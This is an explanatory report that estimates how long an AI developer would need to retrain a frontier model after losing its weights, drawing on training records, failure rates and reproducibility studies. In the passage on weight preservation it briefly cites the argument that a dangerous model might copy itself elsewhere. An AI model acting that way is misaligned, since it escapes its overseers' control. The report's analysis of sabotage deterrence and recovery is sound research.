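# How long losing trained model weights would delay a well-resourced AI project

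## What is lost, what remains and how the delay is counted

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, and they are stored as files. The largest language models have trillions of weights, and finding good values takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips. If every copy of the files disappeared but the chips, code, training data and staff remained, a rich and competent AI project could train the model again. It is unclear how long that would take, or how much longer it would take if some of those resources were lost too. Nobody has observed such a loss at a leading developer, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence.

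Interest in the question comes mainly from national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such a threat deters far more if the victim would need two years to recover than if it would need two weeks. On the defender's side, the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance.

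### From raw data to a finished model

Most developers keep the details of training private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, but the stages of its training broadly resemble those of bigger projects.

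The team first collected and cleaned about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources, and mixed a training set of about 6 trillion from that pool. Then came pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The model started with random weights and predicted the next token in the training text. After each batch, the software adjusted every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A batch for the 32-billion-weight model held about 8 million tokens and the run covered 5.5 trillion, so the software made well over half a million of these adjustments. Two short stages of the same kind followed, one on text rich in mathematics and code, the other on text rich in long documents.

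What comes out at this point is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal but is poor at doing what a user asks. Post-training fixes that, and for Olmo 3 it had three parts:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, here to about 2.25 million prompts;
- preference tuning, in which it sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one;
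- reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and earns a reward when an automatic checker, or another language model acting as judge, approves of the answer.

The team generated many of the worked answers with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two open models from Chinese developers. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and the model that produces them is called the teacher model. For the preference pairs, the better answer came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

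A project rebuilding a lost model can do without the teacher if the teacher's answers are saved on disk, but it needs a working judge throughout reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's teachers belonged to other organisations, whereas a leading commercial developer is more likely to use its own earlier or larger models as teachers. A disaster that destroyed the developer's weights could destroy those teachers too.

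The first finished 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. Pre-training and the two short stages after it took 47 days, and post-training took 9. The 56 days exclude most of the research, because the team had already worked out its methods on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied them quickly to the larger one.

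The recipe records that earlier work. It consists of the code, settings, data mixture, schedule and order of stages needed to train the model again. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open 16-billion-weight model trained on AMD chips, gives an example of a full recipe. It lists training configurations, data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols, released together with the weights from every major stage. A project that still has its full recipe can skip most of the research and go straight to the training run.

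A project that loses its weights but keeps its training recipe still can't skip all of the original development work. Ettinger and colleagues chose between candidate models partly by asking them "vibe-test" questions and judging the replies, and a sense of what a good reply looks like is hard to write down. Such unrecorded skill is called tacit knowledge. The recipe may also save fewer days than one would expect. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment) at the same time, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Knowing the best rate in advance would have freed three quarters of the chips, but it would have saved no training time unless the team used the spare chips to speed up the remaining run.

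### What a checkpoint holds

During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of the whole run. A checkpoint meant for resuming training also holds the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer stores two running averages for every weight, one tracking the recent direction of adjustment and the other its typical size. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls this optimizer state essential for restarting a run, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause spikes in the error, or erratic updates, when training resumes.

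The optimizer state also makes up most of a checkpoint's size. A weight in the usual 16-bit format takes 2 bytes. A resumable checkpoint adds a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes) and two 32-bit averages (8 bytes), bringing the total to 14 bytes per weight. *LLMTailor* therefore estimates that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. A system that saves only the 32-bit values needs 12 bytes per weight.

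A training run can resume on different machines from those it started on. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint format that lets the number and arrangement of chips change between sessions. So if a single recent checkpoint survived in another building, the project would lose only the work done since that save. A copy of the finished weights alone would still let the project run the model, and fine-tune it further, straight away.

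### The thought experiment and its five cases

Suppose that, for whatever reason, no such copy exists anywhere. The loss happens once, the project can start rebuilding immediately, and other organisations' models survive, including those anyone can download. What else the project has lost varies by case.

| Case | What the project loses | What it can rebuild with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its newest model, with all checkpoints of it | Older models, data, code, staff, chips |
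| B | All its models and checkpoints | Data, code, staff, chips |
| C | As in B, plus data and code | Staff, chips |
| D | As in B, plus key staff | Data, code, chips, the remaining staff |
| E | As in B, plus much of the compute | Data, code, staff, the remaining chips |

B is the reference case. C, D and E each add one further loss to B, so that the effects of losing data and code, people or chips can be seen separately. The difference between A and B is easy to underestimate. In A, the project can still use last year's model to serve its customers, write its code and act as a teacher model, while in B it can do none of this unless it borrows a model from someone else.

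### How strong the premise is

The premise is very strong, mainly because the files are small. The big US developers do not publish the size of their best models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI does. Moonshot says its Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, came close to Anthropic's Fable model in performance (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026), which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a frontier model. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a compressed format of about 4 bits each. The published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026).

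So the whole model fits on a portable hard drive. In the 16-bit format it would take 5.6 terabytes, and a resumable checkpoint with Adam-style optimizer state would take about 34 to 39 terabytes. The best closed models may well be larger, but even one with five times as many weights would take 28 terabytes at 16 bits, which would fit on one or two of the largest hard drives on sale.

Model weights are small files that many machines need, so copies tend to end up in many places. The training cluster and any backup storage hold copies, as does every site that serves the model to users. At those sites, each group of chips answering requests must hold a full copy in memory, so a popular model probably exists in hundreds of copies at least. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, and some government agencies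 run models on isolated networks. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected this to become less common.

An open model's weights are not lost when its developer loses its own copies, because other companies have them too. Seven companies were already offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a single marketplace when Willison wrote about the release, and within three weeks NVIDIA (2026) had published a repackaged version, so Moonshot could not destroy every copy even if it tried.

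Some copies exist because a developer has promised to keep them. Anthropic made the clearest public promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). It committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other developers. Anthropic has since gone a little further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Its weights are therefore still on working servers as well as in an archive.

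The promise would only partly insure against the loss in the thought experiment. It commits Anthropic not to discard weights, but it doesn't commit the company to protecting them from others or specify how many copies it will keep or where. It also leaves out checkpoints from unfinished runs and models that have not yet reached significant use. A developer might even have good reason to break such a promise. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a model proved dangerous enough, keeping its weights after shutting it down could be reckless, since someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere.

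Case A is the most believable of the five, because a model that finished training last week, or is still in training, may exist only on one cluster and its backup storage. Case B requires the loss of every older model from every server, partner and archive, which is hard to picture short of a war or a deliberate decision by the developer. In case C, the loss of the code is the hardest part to believe, because the code is tiny and engineers keep working copies of it. Training data is much larger. At roughly 4 bytes per token, Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens come to about 24 terabytes of text, compared with 64 gigabytes for the finished 32-billion-weight model, so a project has some reason to keep fewer copies of its data than of its weights.

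### Three measures of delay

"Delay" can mean at least three things. Recovery time runs from the loss until the project again has a model as capable as the one it lost. Schedule slip is how much later than planned the project reaches its next goals. Lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and a loss can shorten it.

Recovery time is the time needed to rebuild a model as capable as the lost one, but the rebuilt model may still differ from it. Anthropic remarks that each of its models has its own character, which some users value even when a newer model can do more. A rebuilt model could match the old one on every test and still disappoint those users, a loss that recovery time does not measure.

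Recovery time can be much longer than the schedule slip. Suppose a project finishes a model on 1 January and loses it the same day, along with all its older models (case B). It had planned to finish a better successor on 1 July, after six months' work on all its chips. It now uses a third of the chips to rebuild the lost model, which takes three months, and the rest to continue work on the successor. When the old model is restored on 1 April, the recovery time is three months, and the successor has had two months' worth of computation instead of three. The successor needs four more months on all the chips, so it is finished on 1 August, a schedule slip of one month.

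If a rival was six months behind and keeps to its own plan, how much of its lead the project has lost depends on the date chosen. In February the project has lost its entire lead, because it has no model and the rival has one about as good as the project's was the previous August. On 1 April the project is back at its January level, which the rival will reach on 1 July, so the lead is three months, half of what it was. When the project's successor model arrives in August, the rival is five months from matching it, so the project has lost a sixth of its lead.

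The project could also decide not to rebuild the old model. If it used every chip for the successor, it would have a better model than the lost one on 1 July, as planned. Recovery time would then be six months and schedule slip zero, but the project would have no model of its own to sell or use during those six months.

All of this assumes that work on the successor can continue without the lost model. If the project relied on that model to write code, generate training data or grade answers, the researchers would slow down too, and the schedule could slip by more than a month, possibly by more than the recovery time.

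## How long past training runs took and what interrupted them

A project that still has its chips, data and code can repeat a lost run at roughly the original speed, so the original training time is the obvious first estimate of recovery time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has collected training times for more than a hundred notable models. The table shows seven of the language models, with the number of arithmetic operations each run needed.

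| Model | Year | Operations | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Training time for the largest models rose from two weeks to about three months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and then changed little. Grok 3 needed about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 but took no longer to train, so its developer, xAI, must have used more and faster chips.

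A very long run is often a sign of too few chips. EXAONE 4.0 took 50% longer to train than Llama 3.1, with a fourteenth of the operations. Falcon-180B, the longest language-model run on the list at 180 days, used a tenth of Llama 3.1's operations. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives an expected training time of about 215 days for a model of only 40 billion weights, on a new cluster that the project later had to share with other users.

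Epoch AI fitted a trend line to 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out, and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Extending that trend from Llama 3.1's 89 days in mid-2024 would give about 200 days for the largest runs by the end of 2026. This looks too high because training times have been flat since GPT-4, although that evidence comes from only a handful of models.

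Beam, an open model that the developer Reflection released in November 2026, took much less time to train. It has 501 billion weights but uses only about 23 billion of them for any one token. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But Beam needed less than a tenth of the operations Llama 3.1 did, so it is a poor guide to how long the largest closed models take to train.

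### Is there a maximum sensible length?

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that training times cannot keep growing, because a run that goes on too long will lose to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a date T. It buys its chips on the start date S, and the computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year. The developer then gets a total amount of computation proportional to

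e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The product is largest when the run lasts exactly 1/g years.

In 2022 the price-performance of chips was growing at about 0.28 a year, which gives a maximum run length of 3.6 years. Better training methods have the same effect as better chips, and adding their estimated rate of 0.54 cut the maximum to 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since revised its estimates to a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic progress (the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance) and a factor of 1.35 a year for hardware progress. The combined rate is then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 a year, which gives a maximum of 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On Epoch AI's trend line, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027.

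A growing budget gives a developer another reason to wait before starting a run. At the 2022 growth rates, it would lower the maximum run length to 6.5 months, or to 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run. Sevilla and colleagues added the second case in May 2026.

Developers don't seem to plan this way. A test of the 2022 model against 95 past runs found that the runs used chips averaging two and a half years old, with almost no sign of a trade-off between run length and chip quality. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Developers also keep their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes less money than it does in the model. No run in the sample lasted longer than six months, so the results are consistent with the limit of about nine months, even though the reasoning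 behind that limit looks wrong.

The same mathematics applies when a project has lost its weights and must choose between restarting at once and waiting for better methods. The project already owns its chips, so only the methods improve while it waits. If they improve by a factor of 3 a year, the project finishes sooner by waiting only if a rebuild started today would take longer than 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A project that has lost the weights from a three-month run would therefore finish soonest by restarting immediately.

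### Calculating the length of a run

The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

time = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × share of time running)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves on useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 1, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

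*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format, and Meta achieved roughly 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, on all 16,384 chips. Meta also reported that the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and allowing for 10% downtime raises the estimate to 75 days. Epoch AI lists 89 days. Part of the difference is probably because Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage of the run.

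The formula comes closer for Beam. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip had a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second, average utilisation was 18%, and the run made lasting progress 77% of the time. The formula therefore gives 20 days, and the run actually took 21.9. Reflection's chips had more than twice the peak speed of Meta's, yet each did about the same useful work per second, so a project can't assume that newer chips will speed up a rebuild in proportion to their advertised speed.

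With 100,000 H100s and nothing else changed, training Llama 3.1 would take 11 days instead of 68. In practice it would take longer than that, because utilisation and the share of time spent training would both fall.

### Why more chips help less and less

Each training step adjusts the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order, and extra chips can only share the work within a step. Llama 3.1 took roughly a million steps, most of them on batches of about 16 million tokens. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch size the same, training ran only 1.86 times as fast, because the useful speed of each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second.

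The loss would be much greater at 100,000 chips. Meta spread each working copy of the model over 128 chips, arranged as a production line with 16 stages. Each of the 128 copies handled 16 text sequences per step. The later stages sit idle until the first sequence reaches them, and the early stages sit idle once the last one has passed. With 100,000 chips there would be about 780 copies with fewer than three sequences each, and the idle time would be about six times as large relative to the working time. Engineers could rearrange the production line to recover some of this, but each chip would still have too little work.

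A larger batch keeps the chips busier, but beyond a certain size each extra token improves the model less. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, reports small-scale tests in which halving the planned batch lowered the final training loss (a measure of prediction error) by about 3 to 5%. On text outside the training set, the gain was about 1% at most, and at one model size there was none. The team still halved the batch for its largest model, which has 375 billion weights.

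Larger clusters also break down more often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between training chips, cites an estimate that the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 chips would come in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. Scaling Llama 3's failure rate in proportion to the number of chips gives about the same answer. To keep running 90% of the time, such a cluster could lose only three minutes per failure.

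However, the failure rate may rise more slowly than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips and one every 2.7 hours for Llama 3's job on 16,000. With about sixteen times as many chips, failures were only about three times as frequent, although the two jobs probably ran on different kinds of cluster.

Suppose, for illustration, that with 100,000 chips, utilisation fell to 30% and the share of time running fell to 80%. Training Llama 3.1 would then take about 19 days instead of 75, which is four times as fast with six times as many chips.

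### Interruptions that cost minutes or hours

Because all chips work on the same step together, one broken chip can stop the whole run. Software then replaces the faulty machine, loads the latest checkpoint and resumes training. Llama 3's pre-training had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta planned 47 of these for maintenance and similar work. Of the other 419, about 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automatic systems handled the rest. The run lost less than 10% of its time overall, so the average interruption lost at most about 17 minutes.

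Meta had far more trouble training OPT-175B, a model it published in 2022. That run, on 992 older chips, stopped more than 40 times within two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Sevilla and colleagues note that the team could not keep it running for more than a day or two at a time, because staff had to find and fix many of the faults by hand. Failures took up 56% of the training time, according to a review cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

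The best recent results are much better than that. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, reported up to 97% productive time for a three-month run on 9,600 chips. ByteDance keeps tested spare machines on standby and can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 1%. When it can't quickly tell which machine is faulty, it removes a whole group of suspects, typically eight machines of which six or seven are fine. For the most common type of error, training resumed an average of about a minute and a half after the system located the fault. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) links 38,236 failures to this run, but Wan and colleagues counted those across all 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform.

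Beam's training run went less smoothly, with 103 recoveries in 22 days. Training typically resumed within 10 minutes but took another 34 to 50 minutes to return to nearly full speed, so each restart disrupted the run for about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before reaching that speed. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection introduced fixes that raised the productive share of time from 73% to 92%. That fifth took 3.4 days, and at the same pace the whole run would have taken 17 days instead of 22. A project repeating a run could have such fixes in place from the start.

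A project retraining its model would also have the advantage of well-tested machines. Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 new chips and expected more failures than usual because they were new, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A project that had to replace lost chips (as it might in case E) would face the early failures of new hardware again.

Some faults take hours to find because nothing visibly breaks. A defective chip may return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) recounts. In one case at ByteDance, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible.

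Training can also go wrong when all the hardware works. Sometimes the loss suddenly spikes, and developers usually go back to a checkpoint from before the spike. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM 540B had about 20 spikes, and that its developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. Llama 3 had few spikes, and none required Meta to intervene.

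The largest K2-Horizon model was much less stable. Its team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and normally resumed from the latest one, but 40 times it had to go back further. In one case, the loss jumped near step 199,540. The run resumed repeatedly from step 199,500, and nearly every attempt that got far enough hit the same spike. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but similar trouble started a little later. The deepest of the 40 rollbacks discarded 4,217 of the run's 450,000 steps, or less than 1%. If all 40 had been that deep, they would have lengthened the run by a little over a third.

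Frequent checkpoints keep the progress lost to interruptions small. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that lost substantial progress each time it had to reload an old checkpoint. A month later, the developer saved checkpoints more often while training a model with 123 billion weights, and lost much less.

### Failures that cost the whole run

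None of these setbacks sent a run back to the beginning, but Sevilla and colleagues mention that bugs sometimes force developers to throw away half-finished runs. The records above can't show how often this happens, because almost all of them concern models that were good enough to publish. Developers have little reason to write a technical report about a run they abandoned.

It is still possible to work out how much such failures would matter. Let T be the time a successful run takes, and suppose that each attempt fails with probability p after a fraction f of the run. A failed attempt then wastes f × T, and the average number of failures before the first success is p/(1 − p). So

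expected time = T × (1 + f × p/(1 − p))

Training Llama 3.1 took an estimated 75 days. If one in five attempts at such a run failed halfway through and had to start over, the expected time would be 75 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 84 days. The run would have an 80% chance of finishing in 75 days, a 16% chance of needing about 113 and a 4% chance of needing 150 or more. If half of all attempts failed, the expected time would be about 113 days.

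The formula treats every attempt as independent and leaves out the time it takes to notice and diagnose a failure. For a project repeating a run that has already worked, p should be lower than it was the first time, because the recipe is known to produce a good model. But a hidden fault introduced since then, such as damage to the stored training data, would make every attempt fail until someone found it. If the team notices a problem early and has a sound checkpoint from before it began, f can be as small as 1%, as in K2-Horizon's deepest rollback.

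### After pre-training

Post-training used to be a short final step. It took 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days, but it takes much longer for some newer models. After pre-training, Beam had about four days of further training on specialised data and long documents, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips. The reinforcement learning took longer than pre-training and used more chips. These three stages took about 54 days in total, not counting the rest of post-training or any gaps between stages.

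Reflection found that Beam kept improving as it spent more computation on reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. So the four weeks were partly a choice, and a developer with more chips or patience might well continue for longer. But a project that lost its weights would have to do about as much reinforcement learning as before to get an equally capable model back.

Extra chips help in this stage too, up to a point. They let the model attempt more tasks at once, but they don't make a slow task finish much sooner, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and often has to wait for programs to run. Hardware failures seem manageable here as well. Beam's main reinforcement learning run had 99 recorded failures, and the system recovered from 89 of them without help.

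The K2-Horizon team saved time by training five specialist versions of its largest model in parallel, each for an area such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merging their weights within minutes. Post-training took 13.3 days, with 8.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.7 for reinforcement learning. This excludes the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran experiments or waited for chips. A project that still had its recipe and data could skip many of those gaps.

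Some post-training also depends on people. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, and in each one human annotators compared answers from the latest models. A rebuilding project could reuse the saved comparisons and avoid most of that work, though they might be slightly less useful the second time. Meta trained mainly on the most recent comparisons because they came from models similar to the one in training, and a rebuilt model may answer somewhat differently from the old one.

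Testing comes last. Before releasing Beam, Reflection had its own staff and outside firms try to provoke harmful behaviour, and one of those firms tested the model's hacking abilities. A rebuilt model has new weights, so a careful developer would repeat such tests even if the recipe had not changed. Customers would have to wait for the results, but a project that mainly wants the model for its own research could start using it during testing.

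## Experiments that repeat a training recipe

The original training time is a good estimate of recovery time only if a second run produces as good a model as the first. Researchers have checked this by training the same small model several times. Outsiders have also tried to rebuild models from published recipes, which is harder because those recipes are often incomplete.

### Why a second run gives different weights

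A new model starts with random weights, which software generates from a number called the seed. A seed usually also determines the order of the training data. A project that kept its seeds can start again from the same weights, but the second run will normally still drift from the first, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

Chips round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Training consists largely of such sums, and many parts of a chip work on each one at once. In the fastest software, each part adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change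 between runs even on the same machine, according to *DASH* (2026). The order also depends on how the project divides the work among chips. In a test in *CertiSum* (2026), splitting a model across four chips instead of two changed some of the tokens it predicted, before any training had taken place. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so the differences grow.

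*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differences between runs. The same seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip, and the data order can change with the number of machines. The team removed all of these differences for Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, by fixing the order of every sum and making the random numbers and data order independent of the hardware. Anyone can replay a step of its training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers.

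Large developers increasingly make sure that a training run repeats exactly on the same kind of machines, according to *DASH*. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) mentions that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this for all of DeepSeek-V4's training software. A project could in principle recreate its lost weights exactly if it had such software, its old cluster and a log of every rollback and skipped batch.

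Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model trains on its own answers, and the software that generates them rounds numbers differently depending on how many requests it handles at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible, using answer-generating software with an overhead of about 34%. Tasks that involve live web pages or depend on how long a program takes to run would still be difficult to repeat exactly. A project that had not prepared for these problems would get a different model from the same recipe.

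### How much the results vary

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty training runs of Pythia, an open family of small models. There were ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within a size, only the starting weights and the make-up of the batches differed. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same in all ten runs, apart from two runs of the largest model in which the loss spiked.

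But the models often disagreed on individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which on a test with four equally popular options means giving the same answer to about five questions in eight. Better models have less room to disagree, since two models that each get 95% of the answers right must agree on at least 90% of them. Measures of gender bias varied widely between runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests.

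Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten larger models for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Each had 7 billion weights and was trained on 210 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. The table shows some of the final scores. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical run's score was from the average.

| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
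|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| MMLU, completion format (exam questions) | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

Scores on the big tests barely varied. The larger spread on HumanEval amounts to about three problems out of 164. But these models could hardly program or do arithmetic, so the table can't show how much those skills would vary among models that were good at them.

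In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same recipe had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports larger differences, of 2 to 4 points, for models with 1.3 billion weights, which is enough to hide the effect of many changes to a model's design.

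Averages can also hide abilities that a model either has or lacks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not.

The team found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They made 80 versions of the model, each with different random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained each one on a mix of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others scored at least as well as random guessing. When the team repeated this with a model three times the size, every version scored roughly as well as random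 guessing or better.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from the Pythia training runs could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned to, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average.

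This is reassuring about abilities well within a model's reach. But abilities that a frontier model has only just acquired might appear late in a second run, or not at all, and these are the abilities most likely to set it apart from its rivals.

Post-training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that results varied about twice as much as suggested by the usual error bars, which cover only the choice of test questions. Even when a model's weights don't change, its scores can vary enough between runs to make it hard to tell whether two models differ. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics tests. A rebuilding project would therefore have to run such tests many times to know whether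 it had recovered its old model's abilities.

### How far this applies to frontier models

Madaan and colleagues' runs needed about 9 × 10²¹ operations each, one forty-thousandth of what Grok 3 needed. A few repeats are about ten times larger. In one, the Allen Institute trained its first 7-billion-weight model twice, once on a cluster with AMD chips and once on a cluster with NVIDIA chips. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the two runs had nearly identical test results by 2 trillion tokens, despite small differences in batch size. This is encouraging for a project that has to rebuild on different hardware, as it might in case E.

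Delphi, a family of models from the open research project Marin, provides indirect evidence at a similar scale. Its developers used small models to forecast the final loss of a run of 10²³ operations, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual result, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. If small runs can predict a large one that closely, two large runs of the same recipe would probably end with nearly the same loss. But even this run used only about 1/3,500 as much computation as Grok 3's.

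It is unclear whether frontier models would vary more or less than these. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike in their predictions late in training, while the smallest never did. But both outlying runs in PolyPythias were of the largest model.

### Working from a published recipe

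Marin shows how much a training recipe can leave out when a team applies it at a new model size. For its 8-billion-weight model, Marin started training without a settled recipe and changed the data, batch size and learning rate as it went. During training, the team discovered that it had used an outdated setting for how the model tracks word positions. In a side experiment, the loss rose slowly for no obvious reason. The team ran another experiment with extra measurements, traced the problem to growing weights in the output layer, and fixed it by adding a small penalty to the training objective. The main run continued in the meantime, so the investigation mainly took extra chips rather than extra time.

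The team then used the final recipe for a 32-billion-weight model with the same dimensions as an earlier Olmo model. The loss spiked much more often than before, and after 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable. Marin tried limiting the size of each adjustment to the weights, rebuilding the optimizer state and changing the optimizer, but none of these worked for long. Adding QK-Norm fixed the problem. It rescales some of the numbers in the attention layers, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. Training recovered within about 10 billion tokens. The team had left QK-Norm out because the smaller model, and a trial of a larger one, had been stable without it. About a month passed between the first public warnings about the spikes and Marin's write-up of the search for a fix, although training continued for much of that time.

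A mistake in the last phase of training took more compute to fix. This phase, on 1.07 trillion tokens, used a dataset that contained answers to the GSM8K test. The team had already corrected the software that prepared the data, but an old copy was still on the cluster. The shuffling method was also poor. Marin repeated the whole phase with a better shuffle and different mathematics and code data, which added about a sixth to the total training. The HumanEval score rose from 29 to 43 and the GSM8K score from 55 to 69, far more than most scores moved between seeds in the experiments above. Mistakes in the data may therefore matter more to a rebuilding project than bad luck with the seed, and the project needs the exact data files as well as the code that produced them.

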